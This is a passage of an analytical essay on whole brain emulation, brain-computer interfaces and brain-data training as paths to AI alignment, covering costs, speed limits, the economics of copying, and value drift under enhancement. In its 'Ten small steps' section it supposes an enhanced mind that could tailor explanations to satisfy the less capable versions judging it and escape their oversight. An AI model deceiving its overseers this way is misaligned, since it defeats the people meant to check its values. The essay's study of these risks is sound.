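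That reply seems too pessimistic, since knowing how the brain generates compassion would be useful even if it didn't answer the hardest questions. But Byrnes's argument supports a narrower project than a whole-brain connectome. The hypothalamus takes up well under 1% of a human brain, and the brainstem only a few per cent. A project could map both and record which signalling molecules their cells use, without mapping the cortex.

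One reason to map the cortex anyway is that emulation might then arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI, rather than long after it. Byrnes thinks this could happen if complete human connectomes were already available when researchers worked out how the brain learns. Even then, the natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might differ from the way neurons run them, so developers would have to translate a person's memories into the new format, perhaps with losses, a step that brain-like AI would not need.

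### Brain signals as feedback for AI

Brain–computer interfaces might help with alignment sooner than connectomes. The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three roles these interfaces could play in AI development: enhancing people's intelligence, merging people with AI, and aiding alignment by giving AI systems better information about what people think and want.

An alignment aid could use much simpler hardware, because it only has to read the brain and might work with sensors outside the skull. Long describes three uses, and credits most of the detailed ideas to conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

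| Use | What the device records | What the model learns to predict | What this might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Activity while a person answers questions | The person's words plus some of the activity, or the words alone with the activity as an extra input | A push towards reaching answers in a human way |
| Approval | The person's reaction to something the AI has produced | How much the person approves, and in what respects | More detail than a yes or no |
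| Value learning | Activity during many different choices | What the person is trying to achieve | Evidence that separates aims from mistakes |

The most ambitious use of brain data is to train AI to imitate brain activity as well as behavior. A language model learns to produce the sentences a person would produce, but it may do so in a very different way and then behave strangely in a new situation. Training it to predict the person's brain activity too would push it toward similar concepts. The strength of that push depends on the recording, and a blurry signal from the scalp would rule out very few other ways of producing the same sentences.

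It is easier to estimate how much more information about approval a brain-reading device could provide. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit, and a rating from one to ten carries at most about 3.3. One reader of Long's proposal imagined a device reading 15 reactions at once, such as how funny, exciting or disgusting an answer was. If the reactions were independent ten-point ratings and the device read them all perfectly, the total would be about 50 bits.

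Those are generous assumptions, and a person could supply the same 50 bits by answering 15 questions, which might take a minute. The advantage would be saving that minute and catching reactions that people can't easily describe or would rather not admit. Several of the relevant regions, including the amygdala, are deep in the brain, where scalp sensors pick up very little. Pupil size, heart rate and facial expression also carry some of this information and are much cheaper to record.

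Researchers would also have to find out what each signal means. The obvious way is to record people's brain activity while they report that they approve of something and train a decoder to predict those reports, but the decoder would also reproduce the reports' errors. It could be more accurate than the reports only if it learned from cases in which people report accurately and still worked in cases in which they don't, and it would be hard to check whether it worked in those cases.

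*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023) describes a workshop where 16 specialists compared ideas of this kind. Some participants proposed using brain signals directly as the reward for an AI system, which would test people's reactions to actions it was considering. Others suggested measuring the well-being of whole populations with cheap devices. The approaches that participants ranked as most helpful for alignment were also the ones they ranked as least feasible and slowest to develop. The workshop lasted two hours, and nobody chose to join the group meant to rank costs, so the rankings are only informed opinion.

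### Models trained on brain recordings

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) surveys a wider range of proposals, starting from the observation that people cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, and cooperate. An AI system might gain some of these qualities by imitating the brain's architecture or its way of representing the world, or by learning to control a body from recordings of animals. Neuroscientists' methods could also help researchers inspect the inside of AI models. Researchers have already experimented with another proposal, fine-tuning AI systems on brain data.

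Most of these experiments add a second goal to ordinary training:

total error = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the brain

The number λ sets how much the brain data counts. At zero, the model trains in the usual way, which provides a natural baseline.

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings from mouse brains to help train an image classifier. They showed mice photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and estimated how similar the neurons' responses were for each pair of photographs. During training, they penalised the classifier when its own internal responses to a pair were much more or less similar than the mouse's. The classifier did about as well on clear images as one trained without mouse data, and substantially better on noisy ones. It was also harder to fool with tiny changes designed to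 mislead it.

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) found a similar benefit using recordings from six macaques. They trained vision models to match activity in the region of cortex that responds to whole objects, and the models that matched best also made more human-like choices and were harder to fool. But the improvements didn't carry over to kinds of object that were missing from the training data. This is discouraging for alignment, where the hope is that brain data will make AI behave well in situations nobody foresaw.

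In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2025), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva fine-tuned three families of speech model to predict the brain activity of people scanned while listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on the sound of the words and more on their meaning, and did better than the originals on a range of language tasks. In a follow-up the same year, Moussa and Toneva trained models on several people's scans together. These models needed about a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity, and predicted brain activity up to 50% better overall.

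These results show that brain recordings contain something useful that ordinary training misses, at least for small models, but they provide little evidence about safety. Better performance on language tasks is a gain in capability, so a proposal meant to make AI safer can also produce the spillover that worried Bostrom. The workshop summary suggests that a technique shouldn't count as an alignment technique if it adds more capability than alignment. On the present evidence, brain-tuning would probably not meet that standard.

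Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, fine-tuned several language models on scans of people making moral judgements, on written moral judgements, or on both. Fine-tuning did not make the models' internal activity significantly more similar to the brain data. The models and the set of scans were small by current standards, so a larger attempt might work, but there is not yet good evidence that training on brain data teaches a model anything about morality.

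### Whether values are there to read

Simple preferences show up in brain activity. In *Choice from Non-Choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) scanned people as they looked at ordinary goods without choosing between them. Activity in regions that respond to reward helped predict which goods the same people would later pick.

Measuring what someone wants falls far short of measuring what they value. A smoker who is trying to quit may respond strongly to a cigarette, and a device that measured the response would detect a desire for one, which in a sense is correct. But the smoker would rather not want it, and an AI system that kept offering cigarettes would be serving the craving against the person's own judgement. Someone's considered view about smoking, or about how to treat animals or future generations, may not exist as a steady signal in the brain, because people often work out such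 views by talking and arguing, and change them as they go.

Brain activity is also ambiguous. The insula, for example, responds to disgust, pain and a racing heart, so activity there doesn't establish that a person objects to something. Decoders work best when researchers know what the person is attending to. Kunz and colleagues' imagined-speech decoder mostly failed on answers to open-ended prompts, and a moral outlook is much less like a sentence than those answers were.

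Brain data has a more modest use in value learning that these objections don't rule out. Behaviour alone often can't show whether someone made a mistake or got what they wanted. A person who buys a lottery ticket may have misjudged the odds, or may understand them and enjoy a week of hoping. An AI system designed to help that person would need to distinguish between these cases. A brain recording that showed what the person expected when they bought the ticket could help, even if nobody ever found a place in the brain where values are stored.

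The person could also explain why they bought it, so an interface is useful only if it reveals more than their explanation does. A fair test would give two AI systems the same hour of someone's time, one with only the person's answers and the other with their answers and brain activity. It would then compare how well each system predicted the judgements the person still stood by a month later. None of the experiments described here tried this.

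## What fast, copyable emulations would change

A working human emulation would be a person stored as a file of a few petabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips could copy the person, pause them, return them to an earlier state, run them faster or slower, or edit them, none of which is possible with a biological brain.

Two emulations started from the same file would have the same memories and skills at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. A copy of a trained lawyer could start work at once, without twenty years of growing up and studying. Making the copy would also be quick, because each chip would load only its own part of the brain. At one gigabyte a second, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory would fill in 80 seconds.

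A paused emulation would notice no gap when it restarted. Its owner could save its state every night and restore the last good copy after an accident. Sandberg and Bostrom link this prospect to "digital immortality". A full saved state would take up one to three petabytes, which would cost $20,000 to $60,000 a month to store at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. Saving only the synapses that had changed would be cheaper.

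Programmers could edit an emulation long before such edits were useful. They could change the strength of any synapse, or imitate a drug by changing how a whole class of receptors responds, but they would rarely know how a change would affect the emulated person.

### The hourly cost and the speed limit

If one emulation needs 20,000 GPUs, as estimated earlier, and each rents for $2 an hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run. With the range of 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs, the cost is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The 2026 memo on emulation puts a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour.

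Running the emulation faster would spread that cost over more work. Salamon (2011) points out that biological minds run at a fixed rate, while software can move to faster hardware as soon as it exists. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times. An emulation running on 20,000 GPUs would lose nearly all of this millionfold advantage, because neurons wouldn't have their own circuits and each GPU would have to do the calculations for 4.3 million of them.

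The model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. The chips therefore have 100 microseconds to finish each step at human speed, and 100/N microseconds at N times human speed.

| Speed | Time for each step | What the chips could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 microseconds | The calculations and the messages between chips, with time to spare |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | About 11 microseconds of calculation, leaving 9 for messages |
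| 10 times | 10 microseconds | Not quite the calculations alone |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | Roughly one message between chips and a reply |
| 10,000 times | 0.01 microseconds | The calculations alone would need about 23 million GPUs |

The memo concludes that the ceiling is near five times human speed. Its figure of 11 microseconds is based on chips running at peak speed and storing numbers at half the usual precision. At the usual precision, the calculations would take 22 microseconds, and the ceiling would fall below five even without counting the time the chips spend sending messages. The Fudan simulation, the largest so far, ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain, so five times human speed looks optimistic for today's hardware.

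An owner with more money could run the emulation faster. Ten times as many GPUs would cut the calculation time to about one microsecond a step, for $400,000 an hour. Messages between chips might also cause less delay than the table suggests. A spike takes several milliseconds to travel between distant parts of the brain, so chips that hold distant regions wouldn't have to exchange messages at every step. Tens of times human speed might therefore be possible at a very high price, but Bostrom's figure of ten thousand times human speed would take more than half of the world's AI chips.

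An emulation running at five times human speed does five hours of work for $40,000, or $8,000 per hour, which is still 40 times the senior worker's hourly cost.

### Hanson's falling wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) works out what would happen if emulations were cheap, assuming that people learn to copy brains before they can write software of equal ability. In his example, an investor offers to lend an emulated contract lawyer the money for a second copy's hardware, which the copy will repay from its wages. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would still be worth living.

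As long as lawyers earn more than a copy costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes their wages down. Copying stops when

wage = cost of hardware + the least that a willing copy will accept

Even if most emulated people refused to live like this, a single willing lawyer could fill the whole profession with copies of herself. Emulations could also borrow to train for other professions. Investors would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and copies of those people would soon make up most of the population.

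Hanson expects total wealth to rise while wages fall. People who own shares, land or loans to emulations could stop working and still get richer, while people who own nothing but their ability to work would lose badly. He advises people to diversify, and suggests taxing emulations, rather than banning them, to compensate the losers. His argument about wages is more convincing than his hope that nearly everyone could gain, because many people own very little capital and, as he admits, governments have often failed to arrange this kind of compensation.

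Hanson also expects much faster economic growth. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he argued that if a new transition followed the pattern of the past two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, and the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, however, and two past transitions are weak evidence for a third. In his later book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, he still describes an economy that doubles every few weeks.

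None of this could start at a cost of $8,000 an hour, because a copy earning a senior worker's wage would never repay its loan. There would also be too few copies to lower wages much. The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run only 2,000 emulations. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a similar early stage, in which expensive machines do only the few jobs that suit them best and raise human wages by making other workers more productive. Wages fall later, when machines are cheap enough to take over most jobs.

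Bryan Caplan, another economist, thinks Hanson has the wrong kind of worker in mind. In Econlib (2016), he argues that employers would copy docile people and coerce them. An owner could run a few dozen copies of a person under threat of death to find out how much the person can do, then demand that much from every other copy. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he had read up on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to think all emulations would be slaves. Caplan answered, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that everything depends on which people get emulated, which no standard theory predicts.

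Caplan's objection matters a great deal for the emulations but barely changes the forecast for everyone else. Whether the copies are free or enslaved, their labour would sell for little more than the cost of running them, and biological lawyers would have to compete with that price.

### Copies that act as one

In Hanson's market, the copies are rivals who share a past. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition in such a market would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of copies whose members are willing to die for the group.

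The advantage comes from deleting copies freely. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save one member's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. For a longer job, a copy could first learn the background, and the group could then save that copy's state and start fresh copies from it for the rest of the work.

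Once wages fell to the cost of hardware, a group that got even slightly more work out of each chip could outbid others for chips, and emulations that refused to be deleted could no longer afford to run.

Superorganisms could also ensure their members' loyalty. They could test thousands of copies in staged situations, pick a saved state that had proved trustworthy, and replace each copy with a fresh one from that state before its experiences changed its values. Copies of one reliable person could then staff an entire army or civil service. Shulman thinks this would make a single world authority easier to create. Such an authority could stop a ruinous race between emulations, or it could become a permanent tyranny.

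He also suggests using emulations in arms control. Rival countries could form inspection teams that included copies loyal to each side, and any member could raise the alarm. Restoring the inspectors to an earlier state afterwards would erase any secrets they had learned, so countries would have less reason to keep them out.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain and don't guarantee good coordination. Two copies that both want a project to succeed can still waste a week doing the same work. People already share values much more within a team than across a nation, and he sees no reason for emulations to differ greatly. A group that keeps returning to one saved state also loses what its copies learn. If one copy gets better at tax law and another at negotiation, there may be no way to combine their skills.

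Hanson thinks ordinary contracts would bring most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This is a good answer where courts work well but a weaker one elsewhere, because a copy might change its mind when the time came and someone would have to enforce the deal. Loyal copies would have their clearest advantage in short, repetitive jobs and in work that has to stay secret.

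Hardware costs also limit this plan. Even if an emulation were four times as productive because it always worked at its best, an hour's worth of work would still cost $2,000, ten times as much as hiring the senior worker.

### Going beyond human level

A million copies of someone are no cleverer than that person, even if they get far more done. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if human-level AI comes from an "extendible" method, AI above human level should follow soon after. He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems.

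Machine learning can probably be improved to produce more intelligent systems, because engineers can refine the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers points out that getting better at ordinary reproduction wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation looks more like reproduction, because making an accurate copy more accurate only brings it closer to the original. Running the copy faster wouldn't make it more intelligent in Chalmers's sense either, since he treats speed and intelligence as separate.

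He still thinks emulations could help. Large, fast groups of emulated scientists might invent better AI, researchers might learn how thinking works by studying emulations, or someone might find edits that make emulations smarter. Anna Salamon and Shulman also expect emulation to lead to something else. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calls it "not a stable resting point" but thinks it may help people build safe AI.

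Chalmers may be too quick to separate emulation from extendible methods. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same kinds of cells, so adding cortex to an emulation might make it more intelligent. But nobody knows whether an adult brain could use the extra neurons.

Shulman's method for finding improvements is trial and error, with thousands or millions of copies taking different courses or receiving different edits. He expects most edits to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Giving a thousand copies one week of experience each, at five times human speed, would cost about $1.3 billion. Running them all at once would take half the world's AI chips. A week might be too short to reveal a slow decline in memory or judgement. The trial would also be appalling if the copies could suffer.

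One useful edit would not guarantee a long series of them. The gains might shrink, as they might in Good's intelligence explosion, and Chalmers accepts this possibility. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* reports a similar objection from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that hardware improvements over the past fifty years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. The objection applies to AI built from scratch as well as to emulation.

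### Whether hardware or knowledge comes last

The impact of the first emulation would depend on what had delayed it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses this for AI, and Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the argument.

Suppose researchers know how to build a mind and are waiting for enough computing power. The first project to succeed will have barely enough to run a single copy. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware improves, which gives everyone else some warning.

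Now suppose the hardware is good enough but researchers are missing an idea. Hardware keeps improving while they look for it, so when they find it they can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg calls this surplus a "hardware overhang". If computing power per dollar doubles every d years, and the idea arrives L years after one copy became affordable, the same budget will run

number of copies = 2^(L/d)

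If computing capacity doubles every two years and the first emulation arrives ten years after hardware could run one, there will be enough hardware for 32 copies on the first day. After a twenty-year wait, there will be enough for about a thousand. If hardware were instead the last requirement to be met, going from one copy to 32 would take ten years.

A sudden start is more dangerous because it leaves less time to test the systems or pass laws and gives the first owner a bigger lead. Hanson opposed delaying emulation partly for this reason. He added that if hardware were already cheap, the first few dozen people emulated could run fast, gain experience, and fill most jobs before anyone else got a chance.

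Sandberg warned that emulation could also have an overhang if the neuroscience came last. That order now looks more likely, because the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data. The wait for that data also weakens the objection from cost, since $40,000 an hour is a 2026 price and Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the price would fall to about $28 an hour by 2047. If it doubles every three years, the price would be about $310, or $62 for each hour of work at five times human speed. In either case, an hour of work would cost much less than a senior worker's does today, so Hanson's copying could begin almost as soon as emulation worked.

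Sandberg suggested working harder on emulation now to avoid a late and sudden jump. He wasn't worried that the research might also speed up AI, because he expected early AI to be short of hardware and so to grow gradually. Bostrom saw the same possible spillover as a reason to hold back on emulation research.

Sandberg's reasoning fits today's AI less well. Training a large model takes far more chips than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. So AI can arrive with an overhang even when a lack of hardware was what held it back. An emulation doesn't need that kind of training, so a slow start is more plausible for emulation than for AI.

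### Ways to make emulations cheaper

The estimates of cost and speed would also change if a brain needed less computing. Simpler neuron models would raise the speed limit, because neurons take up nearly all of the 11 microseconds of calculation. Using time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1 would give the chips ten times as long to compute each step. Neither change would save much money, because the number of GPUs depends mainly on the memory needed to store the synapses. Leaving out the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses could cut that memory by a factor of two to ten, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works without them.

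Special chips might do more, because much of a GPU's advertised speed comes from circuits that a brain simulation can't use. Those circuits multiply large, dense tables of numbers, while the simulation's activity is sparse and irregular. In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagined tiny mechanical computers running a person at 260 times human speed inside a body 7 millimetres tall, on 16 watts. But nobody has built such computers, and he assumed that a brain needs only 10¹⁵ instructions a second, a few hundred times less than current estimates for a detailed model.

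The biggest saving would come from distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does. A single H100 chip can reach about that speed on the dense arithmetic that neural networks use. If the distilled network fitted on one H100, the cost of running it would be $2 an hour, compared with $40,000 for the full emulation.

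The training data would be affordable, as a year of an emulation's experience at five times human speed would cost about $70 million. A year of data would probably be enough for a network to learn how someone responds over the next few seconds, but learning how their beliefs change over a decade might require many simulated decades. The network would also be closer to an imitation than an emulation, so the main reason to trust an emulation in unfamiliar situations would not apply to it.

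### AI doing the same work

Cheaper chips would not help emulations catch up with AI, because they would make AI cheaper too. The 20,000 GPUs needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 GPUs each. If future models needed 100 GPUs each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies.

The gap is wider for a single piece of work. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. If the model used a hundred times as many tokens for reasoning, the memo would cost $3 to $9. An emulated person who spent three hours on it, at five times human speed, would cost $24,000. The person might write a better memo, but it would have to be enormously better to justify the price.

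People who expect AI to take over AI research imagine much larger workforces than emulation could supply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can do this research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. One scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 900,000 researchers at human speed. Running emulations at five times human speed on every AI chip in the world would supply the equivalent of 10,000 researchers at human speed. The scenario's AI figures are assumptions, but they would have to be about 90 times too high for emulations to match the AI workforce.

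Hanson assumed that AI is too hard to build from scratch. In a 2008 Overcoming Bias post about Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, he still called emulation the most likely route to artificial intelligence. AI now does a good deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated even a mouse. His reasoning about wages applies to any worker that people can copy, including an AI system. If AI can do a lawyer's job, its copies will push the wage down to what the AI costs to run, which is far below what an emulation costs. Emulations would then find paid work only where customers would pay a great deal extra for a human mind or one particular person's judgement.

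## Whether an intelligence derived from a human would keep human values

An emulation would be an expensive way to get work done, so the best reason to build one would be trust in the person it came from. Bostrom uses the term "augmentation" for the general approach of making a mind that already has good motives more intelligent, instead of designing good motives from scratch. According to *Superintelligence 14*, an entry in the reading group on his book, emulations are likely to have human desires "at least at the start".

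People hope for the same from implants. For either route to produce a safe superintelligence, five things have to be true:

1. The person who is copied or enhanced has acceptable values.
2. The copy or the implant preserves those values.
3. The values survive circumstances that no human has ever lived in.
4. They survive enhancement.
5. Nobody else wins by skipping the checks.

If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. These numbers are only illustrative, and a failure would not necessarily be a disaster. Someone whose values had shifted a little would probably still want other people around, whereas an AI with badly chosen goals might have no use for them. But people can also be cruel, and an enhanced person who lost their compassion but kept their desire for power might do things that an indifferent machine would have no reason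 to do.

### Choosing the person

*3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, makes the basic objection that emulated people wouldn't be aligned with humanity, or even with each other, because people aren't aligned with each other now. People mostly get along anyway because they have roughly similar abilities and because laws and neighbours keep them in check. Laws and neighbours wouldn't do much to restrain someone who could think far better than everyone else.

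*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post in favour of enhancing people with implants, recommends carefully selecting people with long careers of helping others, a habit of introspection, signs of empathy, and good reports from friends and relatives. One commenter would also look for people with a record of keeping promises even when that required sacrifice and they expected no reward.

These are sensible tests, but they all measure how someone behaved with ordinary power, which doesn't show what they would do if they could get away with much more. The post's author admitted in a reply to having no principled way to select for this kind of commitment, and could name only one person who would be a good starting point.

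The procedure might also leave a selection committee with few cautious and kind candidates. The first scans will destroy the brain, so volunteers will tend to be people who tolerate enormous risks or who are already dying. If enhancement involves making many damaged copies, only people who aren't horrified by that will go ahead with it.

### Small errors and changes of character

The effects of drugs on the brain suggest how accurate an emulation would have to be to keep a person's values. Common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events. A minority of patients who take Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine start to gamble compulsively, and they usually stop when doctors lower the dose. These patients keep their memories, language and most of their opinions. An emulation that modeled dopamine slightly wrong might likewise pass any memory test but want different things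 from the original person.

Lack of sleep has similar effects. One bad night makes most people irritable and worse at storing new memories, and several nights without sleep can cause hallucinations and paranoia. Genes provide weaker evidence. A change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, may affect how people think, but any effect is small and researchers disagree about it.

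Brains can also withstand a lot of damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. A few errors in an emulation's wiring might therefore do little harm. But the effects of the drugs suggest that temperament is more easily altered than basic abilities, so an emulation might keep a person's abilities without keeping their character.

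Errors in the update rules are especially worrying because they build up. If a connection that should stay the same strength gained 0.1% a day, nobody would notice in the first week, but after a year it would be 44% stronger. An emulation running at five times human speed would reach that point in 73 days. Real brains have processes that limit such growth, and an emulation would need accurate versions of those too.

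Such a drift would be hard to recognise even after a year. With the original brain gone, researchers couldn't compare the copy with the person as both got older. If the copy became withdrawn, the cause might be a faulty rule in the emulation or the experience of dying and waking up in a computer.

An implant avoids the copying problem because the person keeps their own brain, but a device that writes to the brain can change what its user wants. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a region deep in the brain. The electrode happened to stimulate an erotic circuit, and she kept pressing the button that activated it and neglected everything else.

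The post still argues that enhanced people could keep their values stable, because people can observe their own minds and would get better at it as they became more intelligent. It proposes that the implant regularly translate its calculations back into brain activity, so the user has a chance to notice what is happening. The author does not yet have a good answer as to which algorithm could do this and still greatly improve thinking.

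Introspection seems a weak safeguard. When psychologists secretly swap people's answers to a question, many people go on to defend the opposite of what they chose. Even someone who notices a change may be unable to stop it. The post itself gives the example of people with depression, who want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but can't make themselves.

### Isolation, speed, power and copies

Even a perfect copy of a human brain would live in conditions no human has experienced. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as a badly designed AI, full of "spaghetti code" and security holes, that has passed tests only on a narrow range of inputs.

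Wei Dai develops this worry in several posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. In one example, a player finds that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Most people's moral instincts don't clearly settle whether the player may switch the game off, whether saving it first makes this acceptable, or whether it matters that an identical game is running elsewhere. An emulation would have to ask the same questions about herself.

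Running at five times human speed would make her lonely, because a friend talking at 160 words a minute would seem to be talking at 32. She could slow down for conversations, but she would lose much of the benefit of speed. Other emulations could keep her company at her own speed, for about $40,000 an hour each. A handful might be enough, since people lived in small groups for most of human history. But a two-year project would still age her by ten years, and her friends outside would find her changed.

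niplav warns that enhanced people could become "drunk with power", or fail to cope when a discovery overturns the ideas on which their values depend. For example, someone who believes that killing is wrong because it ends a life permanently would have to reconsider once people could be stopped and restarted. niplav still considers superintelligent humans less dangerous than superintelligent AI. That seems fair for someone who has just been enhanced, but whether it stays true depends on how much of the original person remains.

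Living among her own copies would remove another safeguard, because people rely on others to notice their mistakes. If ten colleagues review a plan and each independently has a one in ten chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. Ten copies of one person would tend to miss the same things, so the chance might be close to one in ten. Employers who selected for loyalty would make this worse. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests enhancing a group of different people instead, which would help with loneliness and shared blind spots.

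### Ten small steps

Any attempt to make a human mind more intelligent is likely to have side effects, because each part of the brain is adapted to the others. Williams syndrome, in which a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, may show how much the balance between regions matters. People with the syndrome have difficulty with shapes and numbers, but they often speak well and are extremely sociable, with little fear of strangers. One hypothesis is that the frontal part of their cortex is spared while other parts are smaller, so its signals have too much influence. If that is right, enlarging one region to make someone more intelligent could also change how they feel about other people.

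Suppose a company emulates a scientist whom everyone trusts. She cares equally about curing disease and letting people make their own decisions. The engineers will make her more intelligent in ten small steps. Before each step, she studies the plan and agrees to it. Afterwards, she thinks it over and confirms that she is still herself.

Now suppose each step has an unintended side effect. As she gets quicker, she finds slower people a little more tiresome, and with each step she cares 10% less about their decisions. After three steps she has 73% of her original concern, and after ten she has 35%.

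Her approval after a step, even the first, is weak evidence that her values are intact, because it comes from the mind that the step has just changed. If the step left her confused, in pain or unable to recognise her friends, she would complain. But if it made her care less about other people's decisions, she wouldn't feel that anything was missing, so she would still approve.

Her consent before a step counts for more than her consent afterward. The first time, it comes from the original person, though she is judging a plan rather than its result. By the fourth step, it comes from someone the engineers have already changed three times. Suppose the original would have refused to become a person with less than three-quarters of her concern for others' choices, and the third step takes her past that limit. After that, her consent shows that each version accepts the next, but no longer that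 the original would accept any of them.

The drift would be smaller if the side effects were random, because some would cancel out. Ten equal steps in random directions would typically leave her about three steps from where she started. But enhancement may well push in the same direction each time, since every step has the same goal and changes her attitude to the next. Kaj Sotala gives an example in *Technology will destroy human nature*. Someone who dislikes the idea of permanent bliss might still adjust their brain to feel slightly better. Permanent bliss then seems less unpleasant, so they adjust their brain a little more.

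A better check would be to keep the original emulation and ask her to judge each new version. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes something like this, with earlier versions able to reverse later changes. Bostrom discusses a similar scheme under institution design, the subject of *Superintelligence 22*, in which each level of emulations polices the more intelligent level above it.

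The original person's values haven't drifted, so she might catch the problem at the third step. She could give the new version a set of difficult decisions, make the same decisions herself, and compare the answers. This works as long as she can understand why their answers differ.

Suppose that at the sixth step, the new version recommends compulsory treatment during an epidemic, a policy the original would have opposed, and supports it with a model that the original would need years to check. The new version may understand epidemics better, or it may care less about consent, and the original can't tell which. The new version also knows the original very well, so it could work out which explanation would satisfy her. The commenter's scheme depends on each version staying honest with its judges, but honesty is one of the values that might have changed.

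Emulation allows one more test, which separates the effect of the argument from the effect of the enhancement. The engineers could give the unenhanced original the same argument in small pieces, with as many months as she needed. If she came to agree, the argument alone would be enough to explain the enhanced version's view. If she understood every piece and still disagreed, the enhancement had probably changed what she cared about. If she couldn't follow the argument, the test would give no answer, which would be the usual result when the enhanced mind was far more intelligent than hers.

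Some changes in values would be improvements. Most adults are glad that their values have changed since childhood, and someone who grew up approving of slavery ought to be able to change their mind. A rule that reversed every change would preserve the original person's moral mistakes.

Shulman's method of trial and error on many copies would be worse at preserving human values than planned steps. If engineers kept the copies that scored highest on intelligence tests, the process would not favour those that were still kind. The engineers could test for kindness too, but a more intelligent copy would find it easier to give the expected answers.

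### Rivals who skip the checks

If the scientist spent a year of her own time checking each step, ten steps would take two calendar years at five times human speed. A rival at the same speed who spent a week on each step would finish in two weeks. To finish first, the careful project would need a lead of nearly two years, or a law that made everyone else wait.

Sotala compares competition among advanced AI systems to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of genetic material that biologists copied repeatedly in a laboratory. Shorter strands copied faster, so it gradually lost everything it didn't need to be copied. A mind could likewise lose its scruples if they slowed it down and competition was harsh enough.

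The main rival to a human-derived intelligence would probably be AI built from scratch, which is likely to be well ahead by the time anyone is emulated. Implants might come sooner than emulation, but niplav points out that the companies racing to build more powerful AI could use them too. Enhancement would then help with safety only if it made people wiser as well as cleverer, or if safety researchers got it first.

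So the last of the five premises probably fails unless governments agree to hold back both AI and careless enhancement. Governments could remove the pressure to rush by giving one project a monopoly, but that would give a few emulations the kind of power most likely to corrupt them.

### Emulations compared with AI built from scratch

The argument for starting with a person requires only that people be a better starting point than AI, not that they be perfectly trustworthy. Neither is clearly better overall.

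| | Emulation of a trusted person | AI built from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting it | Researchers can read every synapse, but nobody designed the wiring | Engineers can read every weight and chose the overall design, but understand little of what training produced |
| Testing it | Decades of past behaviour, but new tests are expensive and raise ethical problems | A short history, but new tests are cheap |
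| Correcting it | Persuasion, a return to a saved state, or edits with unpredictable effects | More training, a redesign, or a return to a saved version |

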